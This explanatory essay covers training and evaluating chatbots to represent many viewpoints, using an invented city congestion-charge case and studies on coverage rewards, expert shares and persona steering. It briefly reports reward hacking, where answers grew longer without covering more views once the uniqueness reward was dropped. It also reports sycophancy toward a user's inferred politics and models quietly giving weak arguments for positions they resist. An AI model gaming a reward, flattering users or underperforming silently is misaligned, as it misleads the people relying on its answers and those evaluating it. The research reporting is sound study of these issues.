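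The model first learns a format from 16,000 examples: a list of one-sentence perspectives, followed by a readable summary. It then writes several answers to each prompt, and a program scores them. Training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The score is

*R* = coverage reward (up to 1.5) + uniqueness reward (up to 0.3) + format reward (up to 0.2)

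To calculate coverage, a program measures how similar in meaning each listed perspective is to each reference perspective. It pairs a listed perspective with a reference perspective only if each is the other's closest match and their similarity is at least 0.70. Neither can be matched again, so one vague sentence can't count as several views. The coverage reward rises in steps of 0.3 with the fraction of reference perspectives that have a match, reaching 1.5 when 80% have one. The uniqueness reward depends on how many of the listed perspectives are distinct and reaches the full 0.3 only if all of them are.

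Suppose the references are the three views on the congestion charge, and an answer lists no charge, rebates, rebates again in other words, and a ban on red cars. The answer scores 1.2 for matching two of the three references, and 0.1 because three of its four perspectives are distinct. Replacing the repeated view with the full charge would raise the total from 1.3 to 1.8, leaving the format reward aside. Also deleting the ban on red cars would not raise it further. The reward discourages repetition but has no term for validity, so it does not penalize a made-up view that differs from the others in the answer.

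When Fu and colleagues removed the uniqueness reward, the answers kept getting longer during training. They call this reward hacking, meaning that a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to encourage. Despite the extra length, coverage on the test set was about the same as with the uniqueness reward. When they gave uniqueness as much weight as coverage, the coverage score fell from 54.6 to 43.7 on situations with five reference perspectives.

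Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, scored 47.2 out of 100 on the researchers' own test set after training. Before training, it scored 21.0 with an ordinary prompt and 27.3 with a prompt that asked for several perspectives. GPT-5.4, a far larger model, scored 39.2 with the second prompt. However, the trained model had an advantage because the test situations came from the same collection as its training data. On OvertonBench's questions, GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher, at 0.441 to the trained model's 0.428. Training still helped there, since the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 0.337 even when asked for several perspectives.

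Those last scores aren't directly comparable with the 0.39 average in the original study because they measure something different. The original judge estimated whether a person would feel that the whole answer represented their view. Fu and colleagues argue that this favours answers that take one side, so they told their own judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look for at least one clear perspective that matched the person's view. An answer that described all three congestion-charge camps fairly might score 3 for every camp under the original question, giving a coverage of 0, and 4 for every camp under the new one, giving a coverage of 1.

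The new question is arguably closer to the definition of Overton pluralism, which requires only that an answer contain each view. But the new question is easier to satisfy, and the 0.88 correlation with human ratings applies to the original judge and prompt. Fu and colleagues describe their version as an adjusted setting, not a replacement.

Their method also treats a perspective as a consideration, such as a value, right or duty, rather than a position on what to do. One sample answer, about playing video games when there is no work to do, lists ten perspectives, including happiness, privacy, self-care and the duty to contribute to society. Seven favour playing, so the answer leans one way even though every item is distinct. A similar answer about congestion charges might list clean air, fairness, mobility and personal freedom. The official would learn what people care about but might not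 learn that there are three options, or which considerations lead people to each one.

### Who decides what is reasonable

The choice of people to consult can change the answer more than the training method does. OvertonBench consulted the general public, and when choosing its 45 questions on values, the researchers avoided any that required expertise. Its scores therefore provide little evidence of how well chatbots cover the views of transport economists. Wu and Bodhwani suggest defining a separate Overton window for each reference group, but all four studies of Overton pluralism that met the criteria for their survey used a single overall population.

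The choice of group can change which views count as reasonable. Suppose the city in the invented case also polls 100 residents. Of these, 45 want no charge, 30 want a charge with rebates, 5 want the full charge, and 20 want to charge only drivers who live outside the city, an option none of the experts chose. The developer counts a view as reasonable if at least 10% of a group hold it.

| Whose support counts | Views in the answer |
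|---|---|
| Experts | No charge; charge with rebates; full charge |
| Residents | No charge; charge with rebates; charge for outsiders only |
| Either group | All four |
| Both groups | No charge; charge with rebates |

If the range includes only experts' views, the official doesn't hear about an idea that a fifth of residents support until someone raises it at a public meeting. The experts may have had good reasons to ignore it; for example, the law might forbid it. But an answer that leaves out the idea also leaves out the objection to it, which she will need.

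If only residents' support counts, the answer leaves out the full charge, although 30 of the experts ranked it first and pooled preference training would have recommended it. Residents may oppose it because they would have to pay, or because they haven't seen the traffic forecasts. Requiring support from both groups gives the shortest answer but removes the two options on which experts and residents differ most. Accepting support from either group best fits the original definition, which includes views backed by evidence or by popularity, but the answer is longer and takes more effort to read.

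The choice of cut-off can matter as much as the choice of group. If the developer raised it to 25%, "no charge" would drop out of the experts' window, since only 20 of them favour it. The official would then read an answer in which all the experts want a charge and disagree only about rebates.

Experts and the public may also disagree because one side has its facts wrong. Suppose most of the 45 residents who want no charge expect one to push pollution into the outer neighbourhoods. New York's health department found no such increase along the main highways there. A developer who went by evidence alone might leave out these residents' view, while one who went by popularity would include it, perhaps without comment. A better approach would separate the position from the reason for it. The answer can include "no charge", report that many residents fear more pollution, and add what New York found.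 The position may still be reasonable on other grounds, such as the lack of night buses.

The model's training also limits which views it will express. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, had 27 models write essays on the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people on two scales, from economic left to right and from authoritarian to libertarian. They told each model to write from eight extreme positions and measured how much of the space formed by the two scales its essays covered. Coverage ranged from 0.3% for Claude 2.1 to 67.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and later models from Meta and OpenAI generally covered more than earlier ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the essays, and its ratings matched the researchers' on about 90% of a sample.

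Most of the models couldn't or wouldn't argue for authoritarian positions, or for positions that were both economically right-wing and socially liberal. Some opponents of congestion charges hold a view of the second kind, that the state has no right to charge people to move around their own city. A model that can't argue for this view at length may still be able to summarise it in a sentence, and the people who hold the view should judge whether the summary is good.

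## Reporting how many hold each view

A list of views can create false balance even if it states each one in words its holders accept. The list would have the same three entries if 98 of the 100 experts had wanted rebates. The obvious remedy is to report how many experts hold each view, though readers don't make full use of these numbers when they also read a comment from each side.

### What readers do with the numbers

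*Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) describes four experiments in which every participant saw how many experts held each position. Some participants also read comments from two experts who disagreed.

Three of the experiments were about films. Participants saw how many critics had given each of ten unnamed films a positive, mixed or negative review, and estimated the film's overall score out of 100. Five of the films had pleased most critics and five had divided them. Participants who also read excerpts from the most positive and most negative reviews estimated a smaller gap between the two sets. In one experiment they had to rate each excerpt first, which made sure they read it, and the average gap was 30.5 points with the excerpts and 35.1 without. In the other two experiments, the excerpts narrowed the gap by about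 a point or less.

The fourth experiment used votes from the panel of economists that the Kent Clark Center now runs. Each of 393 participants saw one of these propositions, with the percentage of economists on each side:

| Proposition | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93 | 5 | 2 |
| Surge pricing for taxis makes consumers better off | 86 | 10 | 4 |
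| Automation is a central reason for stagnant US median wages | 40 | 35 | 24 |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38 | 27 | 36 |

For the first two propositions, reading one comment from each side lowered participants' ratings of how much the economists agreed. It also made them less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. For the last two, the comments made little difference to perceived agreement. The order of the percentages and comments had no clear effect.

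Stating the shares therefore didn't fully correct the distortion. It may have corrected part of it, but these experiments can't show how much, because everyone who read the comments also saw the numbers. Other evidence suggests that the numbers help. Koehler cites earlier studies in which telling readers where most experts stood weakened the effect of balanced coverage. Northwestern University's *the dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes an experiment in which stating the expert consensus led readers to give less weight to climate change deniers.

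The invented congestion case resembles the last two rows of the table, where the distortion was small. The danger is greater when experts nearly agree, because an official who reads a paragraph for each side may conclude that the question is unsettled. Koehler suggests testing whether presenting comments in proportion to each side's support would correct this. For the carbon tax, that would take about 46 comments in favour for each one against, too many to expect anyone to read. A chatbot could instead start with the share of experts who hold each view and give the minority's reason in one sentence, but a good minority argument may need more room.

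### Training on the shares

A model has to learn shares before it can report them, which calls for soft labels instead of the majority label. The next table shows the training loss (cross-entropy, with natural logarithms) under each kind of label for four sets of probabilities.

| Model's probabilities (no charge, rebates, full charge) | Loss with the soft label | Loss with the majority label |
|---|---|---|
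| 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 | 1.03 | 0.69 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 1.26 | 0.22 |
| 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 2.31 | 0.02 |

The majority label rewards the model for moving towards certainty. With the soft label, the same move more than doubles the loss.

Even when the model's probabilities match the experts' shares exactly, the loss is 1.03. This is the entropy of the experts' votes, which measures how divided they are, and training cannot remove it. Any loss above 1.03 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from using the wrong probabilities. The divergence is never negative and is zero only for an exact match, so the soft label's loss is lowest there.

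Wu and Bodhwani point out that the target is itself an estimate. If the 100 experts were a random sample of a large profession, a share of 50% would have a margin of error of about 10 points. With only five experts, the soft label couldn't match the right shares, since each share would have to be a multiple of 0.2.

A soft label trains the model's probability of choosing each option. A developer who wants the model to state the shares in writing could train it on sentences that include them, but ordinary training on text handles numbers badly because the loss depends only on the probability of the recorded wording. If the recorded number is "50", putting probability on "49" raises the loss as much as putting the same probability on "90".

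### Measuring a wrong forecast

Suppose a chatbot tells the official that 10 experts favour no charge, 70 favour rebates and 20 favour the full charge. The total variation distance from the true shares is ½ (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.2, which means the chatbot counted 20 of the 100 experts under the wrong view.

Total variation distance ignores which camp they end up in. All three forecasts below have a distance of 0.2:

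| Forecast (no charge, rebates, full charge) | Total variation | Earth mover's distance | Kullback–Leibler divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 70, 20 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| 40, 50, 10 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.19 |
| 0, 70, 30 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Infinite |

Earth mover's distance also counts how far each expert must move. Moving from no charge to rebates is one step, and moving from no charge to the full charge is two. This measure penalises the second forecast, which moves 20 experts from one end of the scale to the other. That forecast would make the official think that opponents of any charge outnumber supporters of the full charge four to one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence penalises the third forecast most, because that forecast gives no probability to a view that 20 experts hold. A developer who reported only total variation distance would rate all three forecasts equally.

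### Sampling answers or asking for percentages

Meister and colleagues found in 2024 that asking a model what percentage of people hold each view gives more accurate figures than asking it the same question repeatedly and counting its answers. In newer tests, this gap remains for most general-purpose models.

Drawing more samples only gives a more precise estimate of the model's own probabilities, not of how many experts hold each view. The margin of error on a share near 50% is about 10 points with 100 samples and about 3 points with 1,000. If the model recommends the full charge 90% of the time, about 90% of a thousand answers will recommend it, even though only 30% of the experts prefer it.

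Polling several chatbots isn't a good substitute either. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) put 885 propositions from the Kent Clark Center's panels to 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. Two models gave the same answer 69% of the time on average, compared with 39% for two economists. On the third of the propositions that most divided the economists, the figures were 61% and 31%. Models from different companies agreed with each other almost as often as models from the same company. An official who consulted five chatbots could easily mistake the models' tendency to agree for a consensus among experts.

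Stated percentages are better, but they can still be far off. When GPT-4 stated shares, its average distance was 0.229, slightly worse than that of any of the three forecasts in the table. Meister and colleagues tested opinions and tastes among groups of the public, so the error for transport economists could be larger or smaller.

Gürdal and Torul tried a third method, estimating the shares from the reasons a model gives. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a typical justification for each of the five possible votes, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", on each proposition. A program then compared the model's own reason with each justification and turned the similarities into five percentages. Over all the propositions together, those percentages were closer than the models' plain answers to the votes of the economists who expressed a view, with a total variation distance of about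 0.23 compared with 0.30.

However, the method did worse than the plain answers on individual propositions. It matched the economists' most common vote 29–38% of the time, depending on the model, while the plain answers matched it 45–65% of the time. The scoring may explain part of the drop, because it averaged the five percentages into one vote and rounded it, and averages tend towards the middle of the scale. Still, a method that looks better overall can be less reliable on the one question the official asked.

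### Accurate totals, reversed groups

The same problem arises with groups of people. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, a model swaps the figures for two groups of equal size and still gets the total right. This error becomes serious when the groups are parts of a city. Suppose 80% of residents in the inner districts support the congestion charge and 20% in the outer districts do, and the model reverses the figures. The official would hold her public meetings in the wrong neighbourhoods and offer extra buses to people who already support the charge.

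The errors cancel because the overall share is a weighted average of the groups' shares:

*P*(*y*) = Σ *w*₉ *P*(*y* | *g*)

where *w*₉ is group *g*'s fraction of the population. Any set of errors whose weighted sum is zero leaves the total unchanged. The formula also requires that everyone belong to exactly one group. A developer can't use it to combine figures for night-shift workers with figures for outer districts, since some people are both.

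The method in *Labels have Human Values* addresses this during training. Its loss includes a separate penalty for each group, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the group's labels and the model's average prediction for that group. It gives more weight to groups whose labels differ from the overall pattern. In the city example, a penalty on the total alone would be zero, but a divergence calculated for each group would be about 0.83. The researchers report better calibration within groups than earlier methods on tasks such as judging toxic conversations and unsafe images, but they did not test policy questions.

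Checking each group also requires enough people in it. If 10 of the 100 experts are transport economists and five of them favour rebates, the margin of error on that 50% is about 31 points, assuming they are a random sample of their field. An honest chatbot would therefore report that five of the ten transport economists asked favour rebates, because "half of transport economists favour rebates" looks precise but is close to worthless.

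### Disagreement about facts and disagreement about values

Even an accurate share can mean several things. Before New York's tolls began, the Kent Clark Center polled US economists on whether the tolls would substantially reduce congestion in the target area of Manhattan and whether they would substantially increase it just outside.

Some of the economists commented on the evidence. José Scheinkman cited a 27% drop in private cars, vans and trucks entering central London after its charge began. Answering the same question, Chad Syverson wrote that London's traffic had fallen for a few years but seemed to have come back, though it might have been worse without the charge. On the second prediction, Caroline Hoxby wrote that anyone who claimed to know the answer was "just guessing", because nobody had good estimates of how drivers would switch between areas.

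A percentage alone would not show that respondents were judging different things. Steven Kaplan expected a reduction but questioned what "substantial" meant, so his vote depended partly on how he read that word. Pinelopi Goldberg, asked whether traffic would get worse outside the zone, judged the policy as a whole, calling the tolls "still a good idea" if the revenue improved public transport.

When experts disagree about facts, the official can learn something from how many are on each side, but how much depends on where the experts got their opinions. Suppose 60 of the 100 experts predict that the charge will cut traffic and 40 predict that it won't. If each has a 60% chance of being right, they judge independently, and both outcomes seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds that the majority is right are 1.5²⁰ to 1, or more than 3,000 to 1. Now suppose the experts rely on five independent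 traffic models, each used by 20 of them and 60% likely to be right. Three models predict a cut and two don't, so the odds are only 1.5 to 1. The answer would report 60% in both cases, so it would be more useful if it also mentioned the five models in the second.

Disagreement about values is different. Suppose all 100 experts accept the same forecast and split 20, 50 and 30 only because they weigh poor drivers' losses differently. If the official's council has already promised to put low-income drivers first, she knows what weight to use, and the 30 votes for the full charge give her no reason to change it. She would learn more from a forecast of how much those drivers stand to lose under each option. Residents' values may still matter to her because she answers to residents, but traffic experts have no special authority on fairness.

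Near-unanimous agreement can also support a narrower conclusion than it seems to. The Economic Society of Australia reports that 96% of the panel in the Australian poll on congestion charges agreed or strongly agreed that the charges would bring gains on average if the proceeds were used to lower other taxes. A chatbot that shortened this to "96% of economists support congestion charges" would drop the condition about taxes and turn a claim about average gains into a recommendation.

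A vote that looks like a factual dissent can also be about values. One economist in Koehler's materials voted against the proposition that surge pricing makes consumers better off, with the comment "This is probably a good policy, but some people will lose." Readers who took this vote as a dispute over whether surge pricing works would have misunderstood it.

Surveys can reduce the confusion by asking about predicted effects and preferences separately. The city could first ask its 100 experts how much traffic each option would remove and what low-income drivers would pay, and then ask which option they prefer. It could then easily identify an expert who expects the charge to cut traffic by a large amount but still opposes it.

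### An economists' panel as a reference group

The Clark Center's panels meet several requirements for a reference group. Their members are named and vote on a fixed wording, and anyone can recalculate the shares from the published votes and 1-to-10 confidence ratings.

The shares still depend on a choice of method. According to the Clark Center Forum's *Methodology*, the unweighted figures count every member of the panel, including those who didn't answer. The weighted figures leave out the non-respondents and count each vote in proportion to the member's confidence. Clark Center Forum's *AI and Productivity Growth* records 41 economists' responses to the proposition that ten years' use of AI would substantially raise income growth in the US and Western Europe over the following two decades. Applying the two methods to the individual votes gives these percentages:

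| | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 41 members counted equally | 44 | 46 | 2 | 7 |
| Weighted by confidence | 46 | 50 | 4 | – |

Both versions are correct, so an answer should state which one it uses. The single "disagree" came from William Nordhaus, whose confidence of 7 gives his vote a larger share in the second row.

The confidence ratings are more useful when they are reported with the individual votes. Richard Thaler voted "uncertain" with a confidence of 1 and asked "who knows?" Hoxby also voted "uncertain", but with a confidence of 10, and explained that she had not seen any convincing analysis. The shares count both votes as "uncertain", even though Thaler's suggests that someone else may know better, while Hoxby was claiming that the available research can't support a prediction.

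Gürdal and Torul found that economists on the panel who reported the highest confidence matched the most common vote less often than those who reported moderate confidence. Weighting votes by confidence can therefore give minority positions a larger share of the result. That may be sensible if the confident dissenters are specialists and less so if they are stubborn, but a confidence rating from 1 to 10 doesn't distinguish between the two.

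A panel like this is also narrow, since its members are mostly economists from elite universities. It is a good reference group for the economic effects of a charge, as long as the answer names the panel.

### Testing models against the panel

Gürdal and Torul tested models against these panels, using 45,983 individual responses from 179 experts. They told each model to act as an expert academic economist, choose one of the five votes, give a short reason and rate its confidence. They compared the model's vote with the economists' most common vote. Gemini 3.0 Flash matched it most often, at 65%, and Grok 4.1 least often, at 45%.

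The economists themselves matched the majority's view 52% of the time, less often than 13 of the 15 models did. This doesn't make the models better economists, because a program that always gave the majority's view would score 100% without showing what the rest of the panel thought on a divided question.

The models did worse on questions that divided the economists. Their average error was about 0.43 points larger when the standard deviation of the economists' votes was one point larger on the five-point scale. Some of this increase comes from measuring error against the most common vote, which is a poor summary of a panel that splits 38 to 36. But officials most need to know about the split on these questions, and a single vote can't show it.

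A model's stated confidence might have served as a rough warning that a proposition was divisive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered its confidence on such propositions, but Grok 4.1 hardly did. On average the models rated their confidence at 7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.8 for the economists. Yet the models voted "strongly agree" only 0.1% of the time, compared with 13% for the economists.

These results don't directly test how accurately models report shares, because each model gave only one vote per proposition. A direct test would ask models for the percentages on all 885 propositions and measure how far they are from the published votes. It would have to separate recall from judgement, because the panel's results are online and a model may have seen them in training. Gemini 1.5 Pro's error rose by 0.21 points on propositions published just after its training data ended, which suggests that it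 had relied partly on memory. Claude 3 Haiku's error showed no such jump. If the panel has already voted on a proposition, a chatbot that can search the web should look up and quote the result, with the date and exact wording, instead of estimating the shares.

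## Answering from a perspective the user chooses

The official could ask the chatbot which option best suits a council that has promised to put low-income drivers first, since knowing that half the experts want rebates doesn't tell her that.

Besides a value priority, she could choose the perspective of a school of thought, such as free-market economics, a stakeholder group, such as night-shift workers, or an institution's mandate, such as a transit agency's legal duty to fund its buses. Each perspective requires different evidence to show that the answer represents it faithfully. A survey can show what night-shift workers think, but what a mandate requires depends on the agency's statute and past decisions. Wu and Bodhwani add that a role may reflect someone's responsibilities rather than their personal preferences. A finance director might argue against rebates because she has to balance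 the budget, even if she would vote for them as a resident.

### How the perspective enters the model

The easiest way to have a model answer from a group's perspective is to specify that perspective in the prompt, using a short label, a longer description or examples of what members of the group have said. The user can change the perspective at any time, but if the prompt gives only a label, the model has to rely on whatever it already associates with the group.

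A developer can also train the model on labels tagged with each rater's outlook. Suppose the 100 experts had stated their main priority when they voted:

| Expert's main priority | No charge | Charge with rebates | Full charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting low-income drivers | 8 | 30 | 2 | 40 |
| Cutting traffic | 2 | 14 | 24 | 40 |
| Keeping the scheme cheap to run | 10 | 6 | 4 | 20 |
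| All experts | 20 | 50 | 30 | 100 |

A model trained on the majority label would recommend rebates to everyone. One trained on the tagged labels could recommend rebates to someone who puts low-income drivers first, the full charge to someone who mainly wants less traffic, and no charge to someone who wants to keep costs down. But experts with the same priority can still disagree. Eight of the 40 who put low-income drivers first oppose any charge, perhaps because they doubt that the city would pay the rebates. Each row also covers few experts, so the shares within it are uncertain.

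A model trained this way needs the user's perspective in the same form as in training. *Labels have Human Values* suggests a written reason, a choice from a list of values or, where appropriate, a description of the user's background. If the city had recorded priorities from a fixed list, the official should choose from the same list.

A third approach is to select among specialised models. In a system called Modular Pluralism, a main model draws on a pool of smaller models that represent different communities and picks the one that best reflects the requested perspective. The system can't supply a view that no model in the pool represents.

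### Movement and fidelity

A model can change its answer a great deal when someone names a group and still misrepresent that group. Wu and Bodhwani therefore propose comparing the model with real members of the group before and after steering:

Δ = *D*(default answers, group) − *D*(steered answers, group)

Here *D* is a measure of distance, such as total variation distance. A positive Δ means that steering brought the model closer to the group.

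Suppose the city surveys 100 night-shift workers, and two models with the same default answers then try to predict the result:

| | No charge | Charge with rebates | Full charge | Distance moved | Distance from the workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night-shift workers | 40 | 55 | 5 | – | – |
| Both models by default | 10 | 60 | 30 | – | 0.30 |
| Model A, steered | 30 | 60 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
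| Model B, steered | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

For model A, Δ is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. For model B, it is 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20. Model B moved four times as far and would look much more steerable, but the official would have learned more about night-shift workers from its default answers. Its new answers seem to rest on the assumption that people who work at night hate paying to drive. The invented answer at the start, in which night-shift workers prefer no charge, sounds just as plausible, but 60 of these 100 workers would disagree with it.

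Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking that the improvement persists when the prompt is reworded, and including questions on which the group agrees with everyone else. If night-shift workers want safer crossings as much as other residents do, a model that gives them a distinctive view on crossings is making up a difference.

### Training a model to reason from a perspective

*Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) tests whether models follow a perspective better if they write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before answering. In one dataset, Value Kaleidoscope, the model is given a situation, such as stealing food to feed orphans, and has to say whether a particular moral perspective supports the action, opposes it or does neither. The other, OpinionQA, has 1,498 questions from US surveys by the Pew Research Center,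 and the model has to pick the most common answer in a named group, such as liberals.

The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, in per cent.

| Method | What the model does | Value Kaleidoscope | OpinionQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Reasons step by step with no extra training | 62.4 | 53.5 |
| Direct fine-tuning | Trains on the answers alone | 77.1 | 67.7 |
| Human explanations | Trains on human-written reasons and the answers | 78.7 | – |
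| Synthetic explanations | Trains on reasons written by GPT-4.1 Mini and the answers | 76.9 | 65.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Writes its own reasons and earns 1 for a correct answer, 0 otherwise | 81.1 | 72.3 |

Reinforcement learning did best on both datasets, and needed only 10–30% as much training data to match the other fine-tuning methods. It also beat GPT-4.1, a much larger model that the researchers only prompted, which scored 76.5 and 66.3. The synthetic explanations did slightly worse than no explanations. When GPT-4.1 Mini chose the wrong answer, the researchers gave it the right one and asked it to justify that answer, so some of its reasons were rationalisations. The "human" explanations may not be entirely human, since Fu and colleagues say that a language model wrote the perspectives in this collection and people reviewed them.

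The gains weren't always large. With another small model, Qwen2.5 7B, reinforcement learning beat direct fine-tuning on OpinionQA by less than a point. Modular Pluralism scored only 63.3 on Value Kaleidoscope, but it doesn't need labelled answers to similar questions, which a city may not have.

In OpinionQA, only the group's most common answer counts as correct, so a model trained this way on the night-shift workers would get no reward for answering "no charge", which 40 of them want.

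The written reasons may not help the official check the answer. Zhang and colleagues gave another model the reasoning without the perspective and asked it to work out the answer. On OpinionQA, it reached the same answer as the model trained by reinforcement learning 70% of the time, and the same answer as GPT-4.1 96% of the time. They also read 20 of the mismatches on Value Kaleidoscope, and in all 20 the reasoning considered several points of view. That may be a good way to reason, but the reinforcement learning reward was based only on the final answer.

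Training also steers a model towards a group's answers more effectively than a short label does. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) steered four small models towards 13 US demographic groups and tested them on survey questions where the groups' most common answers differed. The models picked the target group's answer 29.1% of the time by default and 30.2% with a one-line label. The figure rose to 40.6% after direct preference optimisation, which trained the models to favour the group's most common answer over the others.

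Training helped some groups more than others. The models already matched Democrats' answers better than Republicans', and training roughly doubled the gap even though both groups had the same number of examples. It also affected answers to unrelated questions. Zhao and colleagues showed the models posts about personal conflicts in which other readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Training on Republicans' answers made all four models less affirming towards these writers, and training on Democrats' answers made three of the four more affirming, although the posts gave no clear sign of the writers' politics. A city that trained its chatbot to represent one group could therefore change how the chatbot responds when staff ask about something else.

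### Positions that are hard to reach

*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) measured how far instructions could shift the political positions of seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. Each model answered a 70-item political quiz ten times without a persona and ten times with each of 12 personas. Each persona was economically left-wing or right-wing, or socially libertarian or authoritarian, at one of three levels of intensity.

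The choice of persona explained about 88% of the variation in economic scores and 93% in social scores, while the choice of model explained less than 3% of either. The persona figures are high partly because the researchers wrote personas with very different views. The model figure is more informative, because it would have been higher if one of the models had not changed its answers to fit the persona.

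On scales from 0 to 100, the most extreme right-wing economic persona moved the models 52 points on average, compared with 38 for its left-wing counterpart. Most of the models started on the left, so they had further to move in that direction to reach the right-wing target. They ended up about 11 points from the right-wing target and 8 from the left-wing one. Stronger instructions didn't always move the models further. Five of the seven gave less left-wing economic answers with the most extreme left-wing persona than with the next strongest.

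The models had more trouble reaching mixed positions. In a follow-up with personas that specified both economic and social views, all seven models got 6 to 13 points closer to the left-progressive and right-traditional corners than to the left-traditional and right-progressive ones. In another follow-up, the personas covered economics and the power of government but not social values, yet the right-wing authoritarian persona still moved every model's social answers to the traditional side. Someone who asked for the view of a free-market supporter of strong government would have received opinions on family and religion that she hadn't specified. Bućan and colleagues caution that the quiz itself may link these positions.

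All seven models crossed the midpoint when told only to take authoritarian views, whereas most of the models that Azzopardi and Moshfeghi tested couldn't or wouldn't argue for such positions. The results may differ because choosing an option in a quiz is easier than writing an essay, or because the seven models are newer.

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, found a more specific gap in eight open-weight models. They gave the models the Political Compass questionnaire in 14 languages with many variations in wording, and counted how many answers pointed in the direction the persona called for. Chance is 50%. These are the results for the largest model in each of the two families:

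| Persona | Gemma 3 27B, economic | Gemma 3 27B, social | Qwen 3 32B, economic | Qwen 3 32B, social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian left | 84 | 94 | 79 | 89 |
| Libertarian right | 85 | 70 | 76 | 68 |
| Authoritarian left | 89 | 53 | 83 | 46 |
| Authoritarian right | 77 | 81 | 67 | 75 |

With the authoritarian-left persona, the models gave left-wing economic answers but were close to chance on social questions. A search found refusals in only 0.04% of the written explanations for this persona's social answers, so refusals don't explain the result. In one explanation, Gemma 3 27B rejected a statement about racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality. The questionnaire scores that as a libertarian answer, but an authoritarian socialist could easily give it, so the questionnaire may be part of the problem.

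Debevc and colleagues also compared short labels with descriptions several sentences long. The descriptions generally pushed answers further towards the economic extremes in the larger models, but made no difference in models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. Bućan and colleagues used only paragraph-length personas, so their audit can't show how well a label would have worked. Both studies measured how far the answers moved, but neither checked whether they matched those of real people who hold the positions.

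### Stereotypes

Comparisons with real people suggest that models often exaggerate the perspectives they are given. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), researchers gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real survey respondents. The gap between the simulated Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times the real one. As a rough illustration, if 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans supported a congestion charge, a simulated gap 1.8 times as large would put them at 68% and 32%.

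The simulated members of each party were also too similar to one another, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in their answers as in real people's. GPT-6.1-Sol, a much newer model than those in the July audit, had the most exaggerated results. Answering all of a persona's questions at once may have made its answers more uniform, but these results give little reason to expect that newer models will solve the problem by themselves.

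Removing political details from the persona doesn't solve the problem either. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) reports that, in a simulation with GPT-4o-mini, every Democrat described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every Republican said the same of Democrats. When the researchers removed partisan details, the simulated parties' feelings about each other were less polarised than those of real people.

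People's own words are better evidence of their views than a label such as "night-shift worker". The city could give the chatbot night-shift workers' comments from a public consultation, including the ones that disagree. A persona alone adds little. In the test by Spangher and colleagues, personas mostly made the models write more claims and hardly changed the share that matched a real commenter's claims.

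### Limits set by the developer

Developers may decide that a model shouldn't take certain perspectives. Some limits are easy to defend, such as refusing to write a case for racial segregation on the city's buses. But it can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a model is refusing to take a perspective or is unable to.

Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, tested whether models would adopt a lender's policy, using 1,000 historical credit decisions from Germany. They estimated how much weight the lender had given each factor, then described those weights to five models and asked them to decide the same cases. The models moved towards the lender's policy on ordinary factors. The length of the loan, for example, went from 6% to 18% of the total weight on average. But the models didn't move towards the weight the lender gave to whether the applicant was a foreign worker. Four of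 the five gave this less weight than before, and the fifth didn't change.

The models may have resisted because they were trained not to discriminate, which would be a good reason. They may also have been bad at the task. Before they were given the lender's weights, their decisions matched the recorded ones only 44–54% of the time, on a set where random guessing would match 50%.

A chatbot that won't argue for a position should tell the user so. If it gives a weak argument instead, the user may conclude that no stronger one exists.

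### Hearing only what one asked for

A user may choose a perspective she already shares. An official who already favours the full charge could ask how an environmental group sees it and treat the reply as independent support. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that a model may lean towards the user's politics even without being asked. But a user can also choose a perspective she doesn't share, and in some jobs she needs a fixed one.

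To test her own case before she sends the rebate plan to the council, she could ask the AI system for the strongest objections a driver in the outer districts might raise. It might point out that someone who earns slightly too much for a rebate would pay the whole fee. She could check this against the plan and fix the problem, so it wouldn't matter much whether any real driver had made that point.

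Fidelity matters more when she is preparing to meet real opponents, since people often misjudge the other side. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats guessed that Republicans would average 2.16 on a five-point scale of environmental attitudes, but Republicans' own answers averaged 3.73. Republicans came much closer, guessing 3.96 for Democrats, whose answers averaged 4.15. A faithful model could correct such a mistake, while one that exaggerates party differences could make it worse. The official might then prepare to argue about whether to cut pollution at all and have no answer when her opponents ask about the night buses.

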